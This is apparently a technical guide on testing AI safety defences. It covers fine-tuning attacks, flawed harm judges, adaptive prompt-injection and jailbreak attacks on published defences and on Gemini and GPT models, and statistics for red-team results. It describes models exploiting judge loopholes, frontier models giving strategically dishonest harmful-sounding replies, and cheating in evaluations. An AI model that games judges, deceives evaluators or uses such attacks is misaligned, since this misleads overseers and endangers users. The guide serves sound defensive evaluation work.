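A single result after a fixed number of steps can't show whether a defence prevents harm or only delays it. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness and general ability against the length of the attack. An undefended copy of the model, attacked with the same settings, provides the comparison.

Attack lengths should cover a wide range, such as 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps, and each length is best run as a separate attack with its own learning-rate schedule. Zloczower and colleagues took all their checkpoints from one long run. Its learning rate was still rising during the first 337 steps, so an attack designed to be short might have worked sooner than their curves suggest.

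The curves can then be read together:

| Harmfulness of the defended model | General ability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises later than in the undefended model, to a similar level | Stays high | The defence only delays the attack |
| Rises | Falls sharply | Self-destruction, at least under these settings |
| Stays low | Was already low at release | Protection may come from damage to the model |
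| Stays low | Stays high | The defence holds for attacks of this kind and length |

A defence that only delays an attack may be worth little. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks, at roughly 10,000 steps, took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. At that speed, a defence that raised the number of steps needed from 100 to 1,000 would add less than two hours to an attack. If harmfulness is still rising when a test attack ends, the attack was too short, and the developer should keep doubling its length until harmfulness stops rising.

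Each point needs several seeds, and the plot should show the worst result as well as the average. If an attack works one time in five, five seeds will miss it about a third of the time. The developer should also vary the learning rate and run attacks that train only adapters as well as attacks that train all the weights. Two models, three learning rates and five seeds make 30 runs. At 3,375 steps each, they take about 100,000 steps, roughly twice as many as TAR simulated during training.

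The developer should run two more tests, because a flat curve on this plot doesn't mean that the weights are safe to release. The first is fine-tuning on harmless data, which can reveal knowledge that the defence only hid, as it did with TAR. The second is to try attacks that involve no fine-tuning. As Qi and colleagues point out, someone who has the weights can prune them instead, and the TAR and RepNoise papers considered only fine-tuning.

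## Checking the judge that scores the attacks

The judge that labels answers as harmful often sets both the reward during training and the score in the final test, whether the attacker rewrites prompts or retrains the weights. The attacker and the defender can then both learn the judge's errors, and the final test will not expose those errors because it uses the same judge.

A judge can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless reply or miss a harm by passing a harmful one.

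| Error | Effect in training | Effect in testing |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The attacker earns reward for attacks that obtained nothing harmful | The model looks weaker than it is |
| Missed harm | The attacker abandons attacks that work, and the defender earns reward for harmful replies | The model looks safer than it is |

Missed harms are more dangerous because they give false assurance. They are also harder to notice, since developers tend to read the attacks the judge scored as successes, not the thousands it scored as failures.

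### How training finds a judge's errors

Some judges of maths answers accept replies with no content, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of these errors a model would learn to exploit if the judge's verdict were its only reward. A model can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the string and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates to get the string's exposure:

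$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot u\cdot f$$

A string is rewarded about N × u × f times per training step, where N is the number of replies per step, u is how often the model produces the string before training, and f is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 replies per step, a string that appears in 2% of replies and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A string that passes 90% of the time but appears in 0.3% of replies is rewarded about 0.7 times per step.

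In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the string it exploited first had the highest exposure, but that string had the highest acceptance rate in only six. The judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether models would learn to exploit it. On hard problems, models learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one on 13%.

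Models exploited the judges only on hard problems. GRPO gives rare successes more weight. If only one reply in a group of eight is rewarded, it gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if six are rewarded, each gets about 0.5. A well-defended model makes almost every request hard for the attacker, so even rare false alarms from the judge could strongly influence what the attacker learns.

Lyu and colleagues planted the strings in the model before training because it almost never produced them naturally. Control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation. The results therefore help predict which error a model will exploit first, but not how often models exploit errors in ordinary training.

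False wins also occur in red-teaming. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against the safeguards of a financial-services system. Their judge sometimes credited the attacker with breaking a particular policy when the reply had not broken it. In another task, the attacker had to get a given personal detail past a detector, but it could appear to win by leaving the detail out, since the detector then had nothing to find.

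### An audit of four judges

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran the largest check on false alarms in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B) with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The five attacks were direct requests with repeated sampling, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback, best-of-N and PAIR. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, picked out the replies that looked harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

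People rated 1,437 of the flagged replies (about 22%) as harmful. The paper gives the share as 78%, but that can't be right, because it also reports that each higher rating was less common than the one below it, so the harmful share could be at most 60%.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 of these replies. Half of the replies were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

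The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama to 58% for the larger Gemma. Accuracy also varied by topic, but keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised the average to just 70%.

Moving the threshold for "harmful" didn't help. On Llama's replies, JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one with a probability of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, where chance is 0.5. Combining judges didn't help either, because they made the same mistakes. On some requests, almost all the judges consistently gave the same wrong verdict.

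A judge's errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after correction for false alarms. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and records a success if the judge flags any one of the replies. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms over that many attempts.

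The audit provides little evidence about missed harms, because people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This selection also removed most plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly, so accuracy across all replies would probably be much higher than 57%. The audit does show that a judge's verdict on an apparently successful attack is weak evidence. This fits the hand checks by Sheshadri and colleagues, who estimated that in some cases most recorded successes were false positives. The audit didn't include adversarially trained models, whose unusual replies could be harder to judge.

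### How many harms a judge can miss

To measure how many harmful replies a judge misses, people need to label the replies it passed as well as those it flagged. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) uses 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. About 45% were harmful. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

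| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a grading prompt | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a grading prompt | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a grading prompt | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The reported success rate on identical replies could therefore range from 3% to 53%. Qwen2.5-7B had the best precision but missed more than four in five harmful replies. A developer who checked only the replies it flagged would have thought it excellent. Gao used small models and didn't tune their prompts, so larger judges may do much better. The HarmBench classifier had an advantage because its developers built this dataset to validate it.

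A judge's recall can also change when the model's style does. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that style changes that left the content equally harmful could raise the share of harms a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Safety training often changes a model's style. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 20% of the time both before and after training, but the judge's miss rate rises from 10% to 34%. Ignoring false alarms, the reported attack success rate would fall from 18% to about 13%, even though the model was no less harmful.

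### Correcting the success rate

Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. Suppose a judge flags 400 of 1,000 replies as harmful, for a reported success rate of 40%, and human reviewers agree with half the flags in a random sample. The judge's precision is then 50%, and the confirmed success rate is 20%. This rate omits any harmful replies among the 600 the judge didn't flag. If 5% of those are harmful, the true rate is 23%, and if 20% are, it is 32%.

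A judge's precision measured on one model can't be reused for another, because it depends on how often the model gives harmful replies. Take a judge that flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. If half of an undefended model's replies are harmful, the judge's precision is about 95%. If a defence cuts the harmful share to 2%, the judge flags 6.7% of replies, but its precision falls to 27%, so most of the replies it flags are harmless. Multiplying 6.7% by the old precision would put the harmful share at 6.4%, more than three times the true rate.

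Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use both of the judge's error rates instead. Let s be the true harmful share, r the judge's recall and f the share of harmless replies it flags. The share it flags overall is p = rs + f(1 − s), and solving for s gives

$$s=\frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

For the defended model above, this is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, as it should be.

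The correction needs enough labels to estimate r and f. If the developer judges 1,000 replies but measures f on only 200 harmless ones, the 95% interval around that 2% runs from 0 to about 6%. When harmful replies are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating f, so labelling more harmless replies helps most. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set of about ten replies of each kind, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

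The correction is almost useless when the judge's accuracy is near chance. At 55% accuracy on a balanced set, r − f is only 0.1, so the formula multiplies any error in p − f by ten. The judge's error rates must also be the same on the labelled replies as on the test replies, and the audit showed how much accuracy can change with the attack, model and topic. The labelled replies therefore need to come from the defended model under the attacks used in the test.

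Multiplying the number of flags by the judge's precision also works only for counting individual replies. If a test case counts as broken when the judge flags any of its replies, a case with five flagged replies has about a 97% chance of containing a real success at 50% precision, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Errors on the same request are often related, so the true chance may be lower. Schwinn and colleagues advise collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

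### Replies that only sound harmful

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell whether a reply is harmful. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some frontier models answered harmful requests with replies that sounded dangerous but contained subtle errors that made them harmless in practice. These replies fooled every output-based judge the researchers tested. More capable models were better at writing such replies, but the tendency to write them varied unpredictably, even between models from the same developer, and the researchers found no clear cause.

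Some developers now produce such replies on purpose. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a defence that answers attacks with harmless text disguised as a successful jailbreak, for example by encoding it in Morse code or Base64. The attacker's judge scores the reply as a success, so the search stops.

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) builds the idea into a model's training. The researchers made 5,000 "honeypot" replies that most current judges flag as harmful but that are of little use to anyone. One honeypot about writing hate mail begins by telling the user to find invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four judges called it harmful, but a human did not. The researchers then used a preference loss similar to DPO to train the model so that, if its other safeguards failed, it would favour honeypots over truly harmful replies.

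Simko and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3. On average, fewer attacks succeeded and the remaining harmful-looking replies were less useful, while performance on normal tasks held up. Human raters also found the replies from Qwen3 8B less actionable and often nonsensical.

Useless answers to harmful requests could improve safety. An attacker who gets a useless recipe is no better off than one who gets a refusal, and may waste time on it. Such answers also make a defence's failures less harmful, which matters because no current defence stops every attack.

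But the same behaviour makes the success rate an unreliable measure of how much harm the model could do, because a high rate may consist mostly of fake successes. The effect on adversarial training could be worse. If a fake success earns the attacker as much reward as a real one, the reward doesn't push the attacker to keep searching, and the model's real weaknesses stay hidden.

Ordinary users can also get worse answers, which the usual tests may not reveal. If the model mistakes a chemistry student's question for an attack and gives a subtly wrong answer, an over-refusal test will count the question as answered.

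Both readings can be true of the same model. The case for a safety gain is stronger when replies are obvious nonsense, which people can recognise, than when they contain the subtle errors Panfilov and colleagues found, which may take an expert to detect. Developers who use such a defence should report the share of attacks that obtain usable help separately from the share that the judge flags. *HoneyTrap* (2026), another defence based on misleading replies, similarly gives those replies their own grade on a five-point scale.

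### Labelling flagged and unflagged replies

The most direct check on a judge is to have people label random samples of the replies it flagged and the replies it passed. The labellers shouldn't know the judge's verdict or which model wrote the reply.

Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 replies from a defended model. People label 150 of these and find 90 harmful, which suggests about 180 harmful replies among the 300. They also label 300 of the 9,700 replies that the judge passed and find three harmful. That 1% rate implies that the judge missed about 97 harmful replies, with a 95% interval from roughly 20 to 280, so it may have missed more than it caught. Even if the labellers had found none, the judge could still have missed nearly 100.

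A second judge can make this search more efficient. If it flags 200 of the 9,700 replies, people can label all 200 and a random sample of the rest. They still need the random sample because the two judges may miss the same harms.

The labelling instructions matter too. In the audit, people rated whether the model had tried to comply, even if its answer wouldn't work. By that standard, a deliberately wrong recipe counts as harmful. Asking separately whether the model complied and whether the answer would help someone cause harm avoids confusing the two. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) offers a quick preliminary test for judges. It includes harmful replies as well as irrelevant and useless ones, which a good judge should not flag as harmful.

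Labels used to improve the judge's prompt can't also measure its accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed with them 51.9% of the time.

### Checking outcomes with code

When an attack's outcome leaves detectable evidence, ordinary code can replace the judge. For example, a program can check whether an agent sent a secret key to an outside address. Liu, Kemik and colleagues detect leaks of a hidden prompt by looking for matching sequences of eight tokens, and they give no credit for evading a personal-data detector unless the attack contains the required detail. If a reply is empty or the scorer's output is unreadable, they exclude the attempt from the attacker's training so that a technical fault can't count as a success.

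Most harmful requests have no answer that a program can check, but *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes a way to create requests that do. It rewrites maths problems around harmful themes until the model refuses them, while keeping the numbers and the correct answer unchanged. A second version uses strange but harmless themes. If a jailbroken model solves the harmless version but gets the harmful one wrong, either the jailbreak has damaged its ability or the model is answering wrongly on purpose.

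Panfilov and colleagues validated linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, on tasks with verifiable outcomes. The probes reliably detected deliberately wrong replies that had fooled the judges. A developer with access to the model's weights can therefore use a probe to check replies that are too technical for the labellers to assess.

Automatic checks can also be wrong about what happened. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In some cases, a model could appear to have completed a task when it had exploited the test environment, so it's still worth having a person read a sample of the recorded successes.

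### Keeping a second judge out of training

A judge not used in training can reveal whether the models have learned the training judge's errors. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes a learned attacker tested with GPT-4o as a separate judge and with human ratings.

The comparison is most useful when the developer repeats it throughout training. If the attacker's success rate rises from 20% to 60% according to the training judge but stays near 20% according to the second judge, the attacker has probably learned to trigger false alarms. If the rate falls from 20% to 2% according to the training judge but not according to the second, the defender may have learned a style of harmful reply that the training judge marks as safe. People should label some of the replies the judges disagree on, since the second judge could be wrong.

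Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence, because the judges in the audit often made the same mistakes. Giving the second judge a different base model and different grading instructions may reduce this overlap. The developer also has to avoid using the second judge to choose checkpoints or settings, because this would select for models that exploit its errors too.

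## Testing the finished model with new attacks

Attacks used in training, like judges used in training, can't provide independent evidence about the finished model. To learn how the model will respond to unfamiliar attackers, a developer has to test it with kinds of attack that were left out of training.

### Five levels of test

The usual tests form a ladder, and each step up changes more of what the model met in training.

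| Attacks | What is new since training | What a low success rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed training attacks | Nothing | Training worked on its own examples |
| New samples from the same attacker | The wording | The model learned more than particular prompts |
| Held-out attack families, tools or tasks | The method or the setting | Protection extends at least this far |
| Adaptive attacks | The attacker tunes the attack to this defence | The defence withstands this search at this budget |
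| Human red-teamers | People can invent new strategies | The defence withstands these people for this long |

A bad result at any level gives the developer something to fix, while a good one only justifies moving up.

The higher levels don't make the lower ones unnecessary. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of attack against eight add-on defences for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks tuned to the undefended model did better than attacks tuned to the defended one. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give an attack search poor feedback without removing the weakness, much as gradient masking does in image models. Replaying stored attacks takes little compute, so it makes sense to run them alongside new attacks tuned to the defended model.

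### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The most thorough published test of this kind is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They took twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had first reported attack success rates near zero. For each one they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, from four kinds:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, as GCG does.
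- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker model. It proposes a text, sees the defended system's reply and a score, and revises the text over five rounds. The researchers ran 32 such sessions for each case and updated the attacker with GRPO.
- **Search** keeps a pool of promising attempts. One language model rewrites them and another scores the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario.
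- **Human red-teaming** took the form of an online contest.

The table gives the highlighted result for each defence under automated attack. Most figures are shares of test cases in which the attacker succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | About 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on adversarial data | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
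| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check for tampering | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. Against MELON, the search succeeded in 95% of cases when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and still in 76% without that knowledge.

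These results depend on the model behind the defence. The search succeeded in 99% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, but in only 47% against GPT-5 Mini with the same defence. It succeeded in 75% against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

The study also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, the attacks could not have succeeded against these defences, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. These defences suit only some tasks, but because the study left them out, it does not prove that every defence fails.

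### The three defences trained on adversarial data

Of the twelve, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the closest to the methods a developer would use in safety fine-tuning. Their results range from 96% to 100%, but these differences don't support a ranking because each faced a different test.

Circuit Breakers is a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning eventually got past it on every harmful request in HarmBench, obtaining a harmful answer each time. Paulus and colleagues had found that HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks succeeded only 7.3% of the time against a Llama model with this defence. A developer who relied on that figure would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

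StruQ trains a model to keep the user's instructions apart from the data it reads. The attacker tried to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. At first the attacker exploited the score by repeating the phrase many times, which makes a model more likely to echo it. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude any that worked this way.

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools, and reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's own fixed attacks. The search raised this to 96%. Training slowed the attack, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 for the ordinary Llama to 37. Both medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke.

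Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers. Training those on weak or precomputed attacks also failed, and only optimising the attack inside the training loop made them meaningfully robust. The SecPO experiments suggest the same for language models, since adaptive attacks succeeded far less often after training with a strong search in the loop and an improved loss than after training on fixed templates. The twelve-defence study is therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but weaker evidence about training against an attacker that keeps searching.

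### People against automated attackers

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues could compare the entrants directly with the automated search in 29 scenarios. Each of these scenarios was beaten by at least one person, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

Most submissions failed. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, yet contestants still defeated the challenge. A developer who reported the success rate per submission, instead of whether anyone got through, would have called this system very secure.

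The comparison favours the contestants in one respect, because hundreds of people made many separate starts, while the search made only one per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Automated attackers have improved since then. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from another injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, both against GPT-5.1. The human figures from the two contests aren't comparable. Wallace and colleagues, who describe the same comparison, used average success rates, whereas the earlier study counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. They also note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, which is a good reason to keep human testers even when an automated attacker beats their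 average.

### Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind used adversarial training when developing Gemini 2.5, and its published tests show how much results can change from one level of the ladder to the next.

Shi and colleagues gave Gemini imaginary conversations containing private details, such as a passport number. They had it read an email or calendar entry with an injected instruction to send those details to the attacker. Three automated attacks searched for injections that worked. TAP and Actor Critic produced injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search looked for effective strings of random tokens. A fourth method used the successful injections as examples to generate thousands more. The team added these to the training data with safe responses, and combined supervised fine-tuning on that data with reinforcement learning.

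Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The team also used different conversations and private details for training and testing.

The first test reused old attacks. Its 1,799 prompts were built from injections tuned to Gemini 2.0 and used five tools absent from the adversarial training. The attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

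They then let the attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5. The next table shows the share of test conversations in which each attack's best single injection stole the passport number.

| Attack | Model | Email tool, used in training | Calendar tool, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 100% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Gemini 2.0 | 66.2% | 96.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 40.8% | 59.6% |
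| Beam Search | Gemini 2.0 | 74.8% | 98.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 4.2% | 0% |

The average attack success rate across the six pairs fell by about 47 percentage points, but an attacker would choose TAP. Against the calendar tool, the best attack still worked in nearly 95% of conversations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

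The held-out tool made this test harder than the email one, but training and testing used the same attack algorithms. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't quantify protection against other kinds of attack. The comparison between models also isn't controlled, because Gemini 2.5 was more capable than Gemini 2.0. The researchers suggest that this may have helped the ordinary-language attacks, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow malicious ones better.

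A simple warning not to reveal private information, placed in the prompt after the untrusted text, helped a great deal. TAP's success rate against the calendar tool fell to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the same warning. The warning probably suits this narrow test better than real use, where a user may want the agent to share private details with someone they trust.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI held out more when it tested GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's stored attacks succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search. They held out all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs software tools.

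Other tests used new attacks from GPT-Red, attacks by earlier trained attackers, and attacks that people wrote in 2025. The table below groups these tests by whether GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker.

| Test | Attacker | Used in training? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of stored attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | Apparently GPT-Red throughout | Yes | 11% to just under 50% |
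| New attacks in contest scenarios | GPT-Red, able to query the model | Yes | Under 4% |
| New direct injections in held-out environments | GPT-Red | Yes | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | A specialised trained attacker | A close relative | 4.1% |
| Replayed contest attacks | People | No | 0% |

A single figure quoted for GPT-5.6 could therefore be 0.05% or nearly 50%. Some of the failures in the first row may be grading errors or ambiguous cases, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from reaching a perfect score on some tests. That row is also deliberately difficult because the strongest attacks were selected for it. It is a good test of whether training on weak attacks protects against stronger ones, but a poorer test of whether the model resists a different attacker.

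The only row with an unrelated attacker shows a 0% attack success rate, but it used stored attacks that nobody had tuned to GPT-5.6. They appear to come from a contest run by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Gemini 2.5 had also done much better against old attacks than against new ones, so the 0% shows that the known attacks no longer work, but not whether the same people could break GPT-5.6 with new ones.

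GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's replies, so the contest exercise was partly adaptive. But GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks. Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker from scratch against the finished model, which would have been the most informative addition.

Training against injection also didn't obviously help with jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker escalates over several turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, and testing with a held-out family of attacks can reveal this kind of gap.

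### Tests by outsiders

The system card also describes outside tests of GPT-5.6, but these concerned misuse in cybersecurity and biology, not prompt injection. They covered the complete system, including separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers.

Four private red-teaming organisations worked for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before release.

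The UK AI Security Institute tested the system in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests without redesign. Some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The institute often developed these jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

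Unlike an ordinary attacker, its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably have needed longer, though how much longer is unknown.

OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. With the best jailbreak found, the model solved 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. After further work on the safeguards, it solved none with the same jailbreak. Retesting with a known attack is the weakest kind of test, and the institute's results show why it isn't enough to establish that no other jailbreak works.

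*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI measured the later model's robustness at 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the indirect test was the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 2.87%. These are again the developer's own figures.

### What a run without failures can rule out

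Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 would still fail about one time in 20. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

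A rate of 1% can matter a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in k independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A perfect score on 300 tries doesn't rule out a 1% success rate, so an attacker with 100 tries could still get through more often than not. To be confident that such an attacker succeeds at most 5% of the time, a developer must show that the success rate per try is below about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 tries without a success.

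Both formulas assume that the tries are independent, which is often untrue in real tests. A developer might send 30 prompts ten times each and count 300 tries. If each prompt gives the same result every time, the test has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%. Writing more prompts would help more than repeating the same ones.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

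One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose one scenario in ten falls to 10% of tries and the other nine never fall. The average rate is 1% per try, but 100 tries on each scenario would break only the weak one, which is 10% of scenarios instead of 63%. More generally, if p varies between scenarios and 𝔼[p] is its average, then

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k$$

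An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later tries are more likely to work than earlier ones. The developer can't separate the two effects by calculation, and should instead measure the success rate directly at 1, 10 and 100 tries.

In an adaptive search, each scenario counts as one result, however many queries it takes. A search that makes 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios and never succeeds has therefore produced 80 results. By the same formula, it could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

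None of these calculations covers attacks outside the distribution that the developer sampled. If a fraction w of real attacks are of an untested kind that succeeds with probability r, the overall success rate is

$$(1-w)\,p+w\,r$$

If the tested kinds of attack succeed 1% of the time (p), an untested kind succeeds 90% of the time (r), and 5% of attacks are of the untested kind (w), the overall success rate is about 5.5%. Most of those successes come from the untested kind. An attacker who knows about it will use nothing else, which raises w to 100% and the overall rate to 90%. Increasing the test sample from 300 to 300,000 would narrow the estimate of p but leave r unknown.

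### Are unlimited attackers an unfair standard?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and conclude that a defence is not robust if any of their adaptive attacks breaks it. Developers can reasonably object that real attackers have limited time and money, so a defence can be useful even if a stronger attacker could break it. OpenAI, for example, accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort to find them.

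Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers have long assumed a capable attacker who knows the design, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's skill. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would require impossible amounts of computation, as in cryptography. But they don't consider a defence secure in this sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it within a day.

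The attacks needed such modest budgets that an attacker with ordinary means could have broken most of these systems. The search needed a median of 37 queries to break MetaSecAlign in the scenarios where it succeeded. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. One injection can also work in many conversations, so an attacker can spread the effort of finding it over many victims.

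The objection is stronger when a test reports only whether the defense was broken. Saying only that the search broke a filter called PIGuard, for example, would leave out how much the filter hindered the attack and how much it disrupted ordinary use. PIGuard lowered the search's success against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, which could stop a casual attacker. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which few users would accept.

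A developer can plot attack success against the resources an attacker uses, measured in queries, hours or money, and state how much a realistic attacker might use. The curve should continue past that point, because attacks tend to need fewer resources over time and anyone can reuse a published jailbreak without having to find it.

### How to word a claim

"The model resists 99% of prompt injections" is almost meaningless, since each of the figures for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.6 could support a sentence of that form with a different number in it. A useful claim specifies six things:

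- **Attacker.** Name the kind of attack, and state whether it, or a relative, supplied training data.
- **Access.** State whether the attacker saw only replies, or also token probabilities, monitor labels or the weights, and whether the attacker knew about the defence.
- **Budget.** Give the number of tries or queries, and state whether the success rate counts attempts or test cases.
- **Judge.** State whether code, a model or people decided what counted as a success, and give the judge's error rates if it was a model.
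- **Prompt format.** Include the system prompt, the chat template, the place where the attack text appears, the reasoning setting and any safeguards around the model.
- **Date.** Give the date of the test and the exact version of the model.

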